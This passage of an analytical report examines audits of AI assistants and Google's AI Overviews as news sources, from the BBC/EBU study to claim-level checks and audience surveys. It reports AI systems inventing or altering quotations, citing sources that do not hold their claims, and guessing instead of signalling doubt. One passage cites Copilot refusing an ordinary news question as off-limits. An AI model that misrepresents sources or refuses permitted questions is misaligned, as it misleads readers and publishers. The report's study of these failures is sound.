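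Two more false alerts went out with the BBC's logo, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. One declared Luke Littler the world darts champion before he had played the final, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple acknowledged the problem in January 2025. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reports that Apple at first promised only to make clearer when software had written a summary. After more criticism, it turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its next software update. The BBC said it was pleased that Apple had listened, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

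Apple brought the summaries back in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26, as an option for each category of app. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple said it had improved them, and that they now appeared in italics with a label. People who turned them on for news saw a red warning that summarising "may change the meaning of original headlines" and were told to verify the information, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. The warning is accurate, but people who opened every article to check its summary would get little benefit from the summaries.

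These alerts prove that an AI product put false news under the BBC's name, but not how often. Apple let iPhone users report bad summaries but did not say how many had done so, and few people post screenshots of accurate ones. Estimating a rate requires choosing the questions first and then checking every answer.

### The audits of 2026

Chatbots do better in the newest audits than in the older figures publishers usually quote, though the newer audits test something slightly different. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its staff scored the answers to 22 questions for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

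In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers to the same question, which an audit that asks each question once would miss.

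In August 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of six chatbots and four search engines, using 30 questions they had written based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot spotted the falsehood.

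Full Fact compared chatbots' answers with its own benchmark answers on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, and NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots' resistance to propaganda. Neither test measures whether a chatbot reports a publisher's article faithfully, so a chatbot could do well on both and still misquote the Guardian.

The best evidence on that complaint is still an October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU said then that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. It was still quoting the same figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so a second international round had probably not appeared by then.

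### The BBC's first audit

The international study grew out of a smaller one. In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked them to use BBC News sources where possible and lifted its usual block on their crawlers during the test. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the 362 answers. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) lists the criteria as accuracy, attribution of sources, impartiality, separating opinion from fact, editorialising, context, and how the answer represented BBC content.

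The reviewers found significant issues in 51 per cent of the answers and at least some issues in about nine out of ten. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60 per cent of its answers, and Perplexity did best, with just over 40 per cent. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19 per cent introduced factual errors, and 13 per cent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025).

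That last figure is based on a small sample. Tobitt reports that 62 answers quoted BBC articles and that the BBC found eight faulty quotations. If those 62 answers were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 7 to 23 per cent.

Some of the errors would have mattered to readers. Gemini said the NHS recommends that smokers use methods other than vaping to quit, when the NHS does recommend vaping for this purpose. Copilot said that blackouts and memory loss led Gisèle Pelicot, the French survivor of multiple rapes, to discover the crimes against her, but she learned of them when police showed her videos. ChatGPT and Perplexity said that rises in the energy price cap applied across the UK, although the BBC articles they cited made clear that the cap does not apply in Northern Ireland. Full Fact was still finding mistakes of this last kind in 2026, so they were not limited to one generation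 of models.

Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, "but perhaps not as high as we found".

### The international study

EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the second round, in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 core questions to the same four assistants, in 14 languages. Finland's Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of questions and 2,760 possible answers. The organisers removed refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to review, which left 2,709.

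The procedure was the same everywhere:

1. The organisers took the questions from what audiences actually search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and chose those on which the most broadcasters had published something.
2. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster entered each question in a new chat on the free version of each assistant, with an opening instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible".
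3. The broadcasters removed the names of the assistants and gave the answers to their journalists, 271 in total.
4. The journalists rated each answer on accuracy (including a separate question about direct quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising, and context. They could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know".
5. Project teams at each broadcaster checked that every significant issue was clearly evidenced and in the right category, and the central team made a further check.

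An inaccuracy counted as a "significant issue" if it could materially mislead the reader, and as "some issues" if it was minor and would not. The other criteria followed the same principle. An answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true.

Overall, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had an issue of some kind. This table gives the share of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The sourcing, factual accuracy and context columns are calculated from the study's published counts.

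| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

The accuracy column leaves out faulty quotations. Including them raises the overall figure to 20 per cent, with each of the four assistants between 18 and 22 per cent. Opinion presented as fact was a significant issue in 6 per cent of answers. Editorialising was a significant issue in 6 per cent of the answers that used, or claimed to use, the broadcaster's content.

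Gemini did worst in the headline figure because of its sourcing, although it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. It gave no direct link in 42 per cent of its answers, and in 54 per cent it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, typically by using a phrase like "according to RTVE" without citing an RTVE page. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent of answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 per cent instead of 45.

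Copilot's weakness was context, probably because its answers were the shortest, as the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5 per cent), including extra ones that some broadcasters added on local stories, compared with 3 per cent in the first BBC audit. The EBU and BBC treat the low refusal rate as part of the problem, and cite OpenAI research which suggests that training rewards models for guessing rather than admitting that they are unsure. But refusing can also be a fault, as when Norway's NRK asked about one of the country's biggest recent news stories, a doctor accused of abusing patients, and Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits.

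### Four wrong answers

In late May 2025 Yle asked ChatGPT, in Swedish, who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and cited Wikipedia's article about Yle, which does not contain the claim. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot the same question, Copilot called Francis the current Pope and then gave the date of his death. Copilot evidently had the information it needed, so the error arose in writing the answer rather than in finding a page.

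The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham complaining of "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she had said "savage pay cuts". The meaning is close, but a newspaper would have to correct a quotation that changed her words. Perplexity also gave two quotations, one attributed to the city council and one to the union, that the reviewers could not find anywhere and believed to be invented.

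For the third answer, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini replied with lewd jokes from a satirical Radio France programme, presented them as information from the broadcaster, and linked to a video from the Telegraph, one of SPUR's founders, that contained none of it. The reviewers recorded faults in sourcing, tone, context, quotation, and the separation of opinion from fact. The link to the Telegraph video is a real example of the wrong-citation error in the invented story about water bills.

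In the most instructive of the four examples, ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024, or about 11 per cent. According to VRT's source, the researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86 per cent. ChatGPT took the 25 and the 219 from the source but left out the 29.

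The EBU and BBC treat this last answer as a failure of context that made accurate information misleading. It could as easily count as a factual error, because the researchers did not analyse 219 events. The two categories overlap, so a reviewer's choice between them affects the percentage for each, but not the 45 per cent figure.

### What the 45 per cent means

The EBU announced the study in *Largest study of its kind* (2025), whose full headline said that AI assistants misrepresent the news 45 per cent of the time. The study does not show that 45 per cent of the answers were false, though many readers probably read the headline that way.

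Only 20 per cent of the answers had a significant issue with accuracy, including faulty quotations. Another 25 per cent had only other kinds of significant issue, such as a missing link, a source that did not support the claim, or too little context. These answers make up more than half of the 45 per cent that failed the test.

NOS asked Gemini whether Turkey is in the EU. Gemini answered without a link and said that EU membership was too widely known to need one. Under the scoring rules, an answer like this has a significant issue even if it is correct. A journalist can reasonably object to a missing source, because the reader can't check the answer and the publisher gets no visitor, but a missing source doesn't make the answer false.

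It would be just as wrong to assume that the other 55 per cent of answers were free of errors. The published counts for factual accuracy, again leaving aside quotations, divide all 2,709 answers as follows:

| Reviewers' rating for factual accuracy | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely accurate | 1,364 | 50% |
| Minor inaccuracies | 840 | 31% |
| Significant inaccuracies | 464 | 17% |
| Don't know | 41 | 2% |

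Of the answers, 48 per cent contained at least one inaccuracy, though in most of these the reviewers thought it too small to mislead anyone. This is close to the headline figure only by coincidence, because the two figures cover different sets of answers.

An answer with a significant inaccuracy may still be mostly true. For example, two of the three items in Apple's notification were accurate. The study has no error rates for individual statements, but other researchers have measured such rates.

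The figure most relevant to the publishers' complaint received much less attention. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15 per cent misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation. That is a third of the headline figure, but few editors would accept such an error rate from a reporter.

It also misses some of the harm. When SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini counted SVT among the critics who say he has undermined democracy, although SVT had only reported the criticism. A broadcaster with a duty of impartiality may object to that more than to a wrong date.

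### How much the reviewers could affect the result

The broadcasters had an interest in finding faults. They are pressing regulators to act on AI assistants, and the EBU helped found a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", which demands that AI companies take more responsibility for what their products do with news. The journalists were also partly judging how assistants treated their own employers' work.

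The study protected against some of this bias by hiding which assistant had written each answer and requiring reviewers to describe each significant issue. But hiding the names mainly makes the comparison between assistants fair. A journalist who distrusts AI could still mark all four harshly. A better protection would have been to mix in answers written by people and see how many of those failed. Nobody knows what share of human journalists' short news summaries would have a significant issue under the same rules. It would presumably be much lower than 45 per cent, but not zero.

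The checks could also have undercounted errors. Project teams reviewed the significant issues that journalists had reported, which would remove false alarms but would not catch errors that a journalist had missed. Some answers took hours to check.

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across broadcasters. For accuracy alone, the range was 8 to 40 per cent. At the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the figures were 53 and 29 per cent, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). Each broadcaster reviewed only about 120 answers, but chance alone would usually move a result no more than about nine points from the average. The rest of the variation must come from differences in the assistants' grasp of each language, in the broadcasters' websites, or in how strict the reviewers were. EBU and BBC mention all of these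 and warn against ranking countries. They do not report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating, which would have helped to distinguish strict reviewing from bad answers.

### Questions, prompts and access

The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, reviewers found significant issues in 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47 per cent of those about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, and 9 per cent of those about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

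The organisers did not choose questions to trip the assistants up. They also had to settle the list well in advance, which left out most breaking news. Assistants handle breaking news badly, so the test was probably easier than real use in that respect. The test had only 30 core questions, so the 2,709 answers are less evidence than they appear to be. One confusing question would make 23 sets of answers worse.

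The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's work is a more serious problem. Few people begin a question with "Use Yle sources where possible". The broadcasters included it to see how assistants treat their content, which many answers might not have used otherwise. But the EBU and BBC suspect that it also caused some of Gemini's false claims about sources, as Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles. The instruction may therefore account for part of Gemini's 72 per cent. It is a less likely explanation for the missing links, since the other assistants received the same instruction and usually provided links.

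Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers also removed those blocks while they collected the answers. This could have affected the results in either direction, because an assistant with access to good reporting should make fewer mistakes about the news but has more opportunity to misquote a BBC article. The 15 per cent figure therefore may not apply to a publisher that blocks AI crawlers.

The study did not cover AI Overviews, because Google often showed none for current news questions, including most of the study's core questions. It also left out AI Mode, which was available only in the United States at the time. The best evidence for the publishers' two complaints therefore concerns different products, AI Overviews for lost clicks and assistants for misreporting.

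The broadcasters' journalists reviewed answers and did not measure traffic, but some of the publicity about the study combined the complaints about lost clicks and misreported news. The study's foreword cites a Financial Times statement that its traffic from search had fallen by 25 to 30 per cent, a rare figure from one of SPUR's founders. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, wrote that the research had found AI products to be "stealing publisher traffic".

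### Old models and signs of improvement

When the broadcasters collected the answers, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as the free default by the time the study appeared. The broadcasters tested the free versions because most people use those, but paid versions may have done better even then. The 45 per cent figure applies to the free assistants of mid-2025 and may not hold for those in use today.

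The only direct evidence of a trend comes from the BBC's own sets of AI answers, where the share with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent of 362 answers in the first audit to 37 per cent of 237 in the second.

| Significant issues in the BBC's answers | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

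A fall of 14 points is too large to be chance if the answers are treated as independent, but the smaller fall in accuracy problems could be chance. Much of that smaller fall came from Gemini, whose rate of accuracy problems dropped from 46 to 25 per cent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The questions and the products also changed between the audits. The first audit used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which makes the improvement more impressive if the paid versions were better.

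Full Fact's results suggest that assistants have continued to improve, although its questions and scoring differ too much from the other audits' to compare rates. The same kinds of mistake seem to have persisted. In all three audits, assistants presented old information as current, and in both British audits they overlooked differences in rules between the UK's nations.

### The companies' replies

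The AI companies have said little about the findings. After the BBC's first audit, OpenAI said it supports publishers by helping ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users "discover quality content through summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". This reply is more about visits to publishers than accuracy, although the audit had just found faults in the summaries and the attribution. DW still quoted that statement when it reported the international study eight months later.

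Archer said the BBC wanted the tools to succeed and would work with the companies, and the broadcasters did not call for assistants to stop answering questions about the news. Alongside the study, the EBU and BBC published a toolkit that classifies the faults, separating, for instance, an invented link from a false claim that a broadcaster has no coverage of a story. Developers could use it to test their products. The EBU also asked the companies to publish their error rates regularly for each language and market.

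In Britain the CMA dropped a similar demand on Google, having seen no evidence that its answers were less accurate than its competitors'. Gemini's 76 per cent is not good evidence of this either, because most of it reflects missing or misleading sources, and Gemini was level with its competitors on accuracy. The broadcasters also did not test the AI search features that the CMA's rule covers.

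## Researchers' checks of citations and individual claims

The broadcasters' journalists graded whole answers, so one serious fault was enough to fail a twenty-sentence answer. Other researchers split each answer into single claims and compare each one with the pages the answer cites. Software can do most of that work, so they can check tens of thousands of claims. They have also applied the method to AI Overviews, which the broadcasters left out.

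### Splitting an answer into claims

One AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected gave the 2026 NFL Draft's dates, city, venues, TV channels and the time of each round. A language model extracted 13 claims from this short text, including that the draft is a three-day event and that ABC would broadcast it. The model omitted the claim that ESPN would broadcast it too.

The researchers treated 7,491 AI Overviews this way, nearly all of those that appeared in their 55,393 trending searches. The procedure had three steps:

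1. A program saved the AI Overview and the text of the pages it cited, except for social media and video sites.
2. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, rewrote the AI Overview as separate factual claims. It replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone, and it dropped opinions and advice.
3. The same model compared each claim with the text of all the saved pages and gave it one of five labels.

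| Result of the comparison | Share of 98,020 claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page directly supports it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gives 2023) |
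| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The researchers count the claims in the last three rows, 11.0 per cent of the total, as unsupported. They also report that 4.1 per cent of claims conflict with a source, but in a third of those cases the sources conflict with each other. A claim that no cited page mentions may still be true. For example, Coachella may well sell tickets through AXS, but a reader could not confirm it from the links.

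Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM [large language model] experiences might", because the model writes from retrieved pages. There is some support for this. *The Rise of AI Search* cites an audit of medical answers in which even a top system left about 30 per cent of claims unsupported. The share for AI Overviews, one claim in nine, is lower, but it is still high for a product whose links are supposed to show where each statement came from.

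### How reliable the checking is

Using one language model to check another is a weakness, so two people, including the paper's first author, checked samples of the work by hand. They found 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 the model had extracted from 100 AI Overviews. They also found 273 facts the model had missed, about one in six of the total. Nobody knows how many of the missed facts the cited pages supported.

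The two then labelled 100 claims themselves, 20 from each category, and agreed with the model on 98. The model was too lenient on the other two. This agreement is reassuring, but 20 claims per category is a small sample. A model that labelled all 20 correctly could still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time.

The researchers' failure to read social media and video pages, which made up 14 per cent of the links, is a bigger problem. Of the 9,449 claims that a cited page contradicted or that none of the pages they read mentioned, 60 per cent came from AI Overviews with at least one such link. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to 5.3 per cent. That figure is too low, because a YouTube video that supports a claim doesn't remove the contradiction on another cited page. If the unread pages supported only the claims that no other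 page mentioned, the share would be about 6.7 per cent.

Pages can also change before the program saves them. Fewer than half of the claims about climate passed the check, mainly because weather sites had already updated their forecasts. For the few cited pages behind a paywall, the program could read only the visible part, so a correct statement from further down a Financial Times article would look unsupported.

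AI Overviews on news subjects did no worse than those on other subjects. The cited pages supported 94 per cent of claims about politics and 91 per cent of those about business, and the shares for sport and entertainment were near the average. The politics figure comes from only 162 AI Overviews, because Google shows few on that subject.

### From claims to answers

An 11 per cent error rate sounds much better than the broadcasters' 45 per cent, but most of the difference comes from the unit. An answer with many claims has many chances to go wrong. If errors are independent of each other, then:

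share of answers with a fault = 1 − (1 − error rate per claim)^(number of claims)

AI Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, which gives:

conflict with a source: 1 − 0.959^13 ≈ 42%

any unsupported claim: 1 − 0.89^13 ≈ 78%

Xu and colleagues found no unsupported claims in 41.9 per cent of AI Overviews, so 58.1 per cent had at least one. That share is lower than it would be if errors were independent. A model that draws on last year's page may get the date, the venue and the winner wrong together, which puts the same number of errors in fewer answers. Answers with any unsupported claims had about 2.5 each. Answers also vary in length, from no claims to 64, and errors tend to collect in the long ones, which lowers the share further.

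The paper does not report how many answers contained conflicts with a source. The calculated 42 per cent is probably too high for the same reasons. If each affected answer contained two conflicts, about 27 per cent of answers would be affected.

An error rate of 11 per cent by claim is therefore compatible with one of 45 per cent by answer, but the two studies measured different things. A journalist would have passed many of the AI Overviews with an unsupported claim, because a detail such as an unconfirmed ticket seller misleads hardly anyone, and would have failed some of the fully supported ones for missing context, like the answer on water bills that left out the regulator. The studies also used different questions, so their figures can't show whether AI Overviews are more accurate than assistants.

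### A harsher result from Oumi

In April 2026 the AI company Oumi published a less favourable analysis of AI Overviews, carried out for the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of 1,609 AI Overviews contained the right answer, but only 39 per cent were both right and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67 per cent of individual claims, compared with 89 per cent in the study by Xu and colleagues.

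Different methods probably explain much of that gap. Xu and colleagues gave their checking model the full text of the cited pages they could read. Oumi used only the passages that Google's links point to, so it would have counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Oumi also builds and promotes software for detecting unsupported statements, which gives it an incentive to find many.

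The two studies found similar shares of answers with at least one unsupported claim. In Oumi's sample, 52 per cent of AI Overviews gave the right answer but included at least one such claim. Some of the 9 per cent that gave a wrong answer must have included one too, so the total is between 52 and 61 per cent. Xu and colleagues found 58 per cent. Oumi found a higher error rate per claim, but its AI Overviews were much shorter, with about three claims each, so the share of faulty answers was similar.

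Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. It objected that SimpleQA contains errors and is unlike what people search for. The second objection matters most for the claim, in a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald, that Google provides "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". That estimate depends on Google's AI answers being wrong as often for ordinary searches as for questions meant to be hard.

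Oumi also compared AI Overviews' answers to the same 158 questions before and after Google moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 89 to 94 per cent, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 per cent. The sample is small, but if the result holds, Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check.

### Source quality

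Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources cited in AI Overviews was largely unrelated to how faithfully the claims reflected them. This suggests that Google would not greatly reduce unsupported claims by citing better sources. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore little assurance that the newspaper reported what the AI Overview says.

Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite more credible sites than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings of news sites, in which Reuters gets 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other links on the first page of results. *The Rise of AI Search* used grades from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, and concluded that AI Overviews cite more low-credibility sites than ordinary search.

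Xu and colleagues suggest that such broad grades hide differences between outlets. But when they repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's own grades for factual reporting, AI Overviews still came out ahead, so the choice of ratings probably isn't the main reason for the conflict. The main reason may be the choice of searches. *The Rise of AI Search* mostly used old collections of queries, run in up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues ran searches that were trending in the United States in spring 2026, when established newsrooms would often have had fresh articles on those topics. The earlier study also had ratings for only 19 per cent of the sites that AI Overviews cited.

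The favourable result may have more to do with linking less to social media than with choosing better newspapers. Social media and similar sites made up 14 per cent of the links in AI Overviews and 41 per cent of those on the first page. When Xu and colleagues looked only at sites that another list of ratings also covers, the gap in their own score shrank from 0.12 to less than 0.01. A third measure, which rates news sites by how they link to each other, showed no significant difference.

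The sources also differ from the search results below the summary. On average, 29.8 per cent of the domains in an AI Overview appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same search. Google describes AI Overviews as drawing on "top web results". Both could be true if the system rewords the question and takes pages that rank well for the new wording. A newspaper on the first page isn't guaranteed a link in the summary, and a lower-ranked rival may get one instead.

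### Crediting the right article

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, ran the best-known test of citations in February 2025. It gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked them to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that a Google search could trace to the source within its first three results. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "AI Search Has a Citation Problem" reports that the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3.

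The Tow Center's test doesn't measure how often chatbots get news wrong in ordinary use, since few readers paste in a paragraph to ask where it came from. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, so a tool that respected the block might reasonably have failed to find the article. The Tow Center mainly objected that the tools guessed instead of saying they couldn't find it. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts and signalled doubt in only 15 answers. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

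Licensing deals did not reliably help the tools identify and cite articles correctly. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI. But Time, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified best. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies of three Texas Tribune articles despite Perplexity's partnership with the paper, so any reader who clicked would have gone to another site. The companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date.

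A newer study suggests that AI answers now commonly link to news sites but do not commonly name them. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search switched on. Fifty-two per cent of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 per cent named a Canadian source in the text. The share that named one ranged from 2 per cent for Gemini to 54 per cent for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for sources directly, that share rose to between 74 per cent (Grok) and 97 per cent (Claude), so the omission results from how the companies design their products. An unnamed publisher gets no credit for its reporting, but it also avoids being blamed when the answer is wrong.

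Bridgman and Owen also judged that 54 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 81 per cent of Gemini's covered enough of the original reporting to reduce the need to read it. Paywalls made little difference, because the models usually found a free version of the story elsewhere. The researchers relied on AI-assisted coding of the text and did not observe readers, so their results show only that an answer could replace an article. Claude was the main tool for that coding and also one of the models tested.

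### Which publishers appear

A publisher can gain visits from citations, or suffer from misattribution, only if AI tools cite it. In October and November 2025, IPPR put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google Search and examined more than 2,500 links. Google showed an AI Overview for 61 of the queries. Tobitt (2026) adds in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that another AI model, Claude, wrote the queries.

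The Guardian was a source in 58 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 53 per cent of Gemini's. The Telegraph was a source in 4 per cent of ChatGPT's answers. The BBC was a source in none of the answers from either, but it was the most-cited news outlet in both AI Overviews, where it was a source in 52.5 per cent of answers, and Perplexity, where it was a source in 36 per cent.

These are small samples. The BBC's 52.5 per cent means 32 AI Overviews out of 61, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 65 per cent. Citations are also unstable. Xu and colleagues found that the links in AI Overviews for the same search on two different days overlapped by only 16 per cent on average. But chance cannot plausibly explain why the BBC was missing from every answer by ChatGPT and Gemini.

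Blocking is the most likely reason the BBC was missing from Gemini. Gemini was the only one of Google's two products that publishers could safely block, and the BBC did appear in the other. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap between the sources chosen by AI Overviews and Gemini, but that would more easily explain a lower figure for the BBC than a complete absence. OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that do not want ChatGPT to use their content, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*.

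Perplexity's use of the BBC is harder to explain, because the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Perplexity says it works with outside companies that crawl the web and has changed its agreements with them so that they respect such blocks.

The evidence that licensing deals lead to more citations is weaker. The Guardian and the Financial Times are both OpenAI partners. The Guardian was ChatGPT's top source, and the Financial Times came fourth despite its paywall, while the Telegraph, which has no deal, barely appeared. This fits the idea that OpenAI favours its partners, but the Guardian was also Gemini's top source, and its website is free to read. Comparing a publisher's citations before and after it signed a deal would be a better test.

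### Accuracy on the day's news

A publisher's news can still appear in AI answers when the publisher stays out of the AI company's index. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC News articles in six languages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2 per cent of answers. They still chose the right option 90 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively, so they had evidently found the same facts elsewhere. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of answers, which the researchers think may reflect a more permissive approach to crawling.

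Across all six models, 88 per cent of the multiple-choice answers were right, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored nearly 96 per cent. This doesn't contradict the broadcasters' findings, because a multiple-choice question tests one fact, while the journalists marked everything in a piece of prose. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell from 87 per cent to about 70 per cent when the models had to answer in their own words. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

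Suzgun and colleagues used other language models to sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39 per cent, the system had found nothing useful, and in 33 per cent it had found a different source with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English-language pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent. Accuracy in Hindi was 79 per cent, about ten points below the next-lowest language. Only 3 per cent of errors came from misreading the right page, and fewer than 2 per cent from dropping a qualification such as "proposed". The sorting is rough, since all three judging models agreed on only 55 per cent of the errors, but search failures far outnumbered reading failures.

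That should be some comfort to publishers who fear that chatbots misreport their articles, although a test of single facts leaves little room for misreporting. The questions were also unusually precise. When the researchers added a false detail to them, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent, depending on the model, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. Someone who half remembers a headline could easily include a false detail in a question.

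## Surveys of how audiences use and trust AI news

SPUR's letter warns that opaque AI answers could erode public trust, but audits of the answers don't measure readers' reactions. An AI company's mistake can damage a newspaper's reputation only if people get news from AI, realise that something is wrong, and hold the newspaper responsible. Surveys have covered all of this, though mostly by asking people to describe or predict their own behaviour.

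### How many people get news from AI

Few people use chatbots for news, but the number is rising. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report 2026, according to the University of Oxford. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that report, puts weekly use at 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent in 2025. Only 1 per cent of people called AI their main source of news.

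Seventeen per cent of the youngest age group used chatbots for news, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest. Eighteen per cent of the heaviest news consumers did so, compared with 7 per cent of people who get news once a day. The readers most likely to see a chatbot misreport a story may therefore be among publishers' best customers.

Press Gazette, a trade news site, reports that the same survey put use at 4 per cent in the UK, 6 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in South Korea, and that use is not rising in the UK or the United States. The UK figure is the lowest of any country surveyed, according to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Most of the growth in use came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe.

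Pew did find growth in the United States, where 15 per cent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 per cent in 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Another 20 per cent did so rarely, and 65 per cent never did. Pew's results probably differ from the Digital News Report's because someone who asks a chatbot about the news once a month might tell Pew "sometimes" without being a weekly user. Pew also ran its survey two months after the Digital News Report came out.

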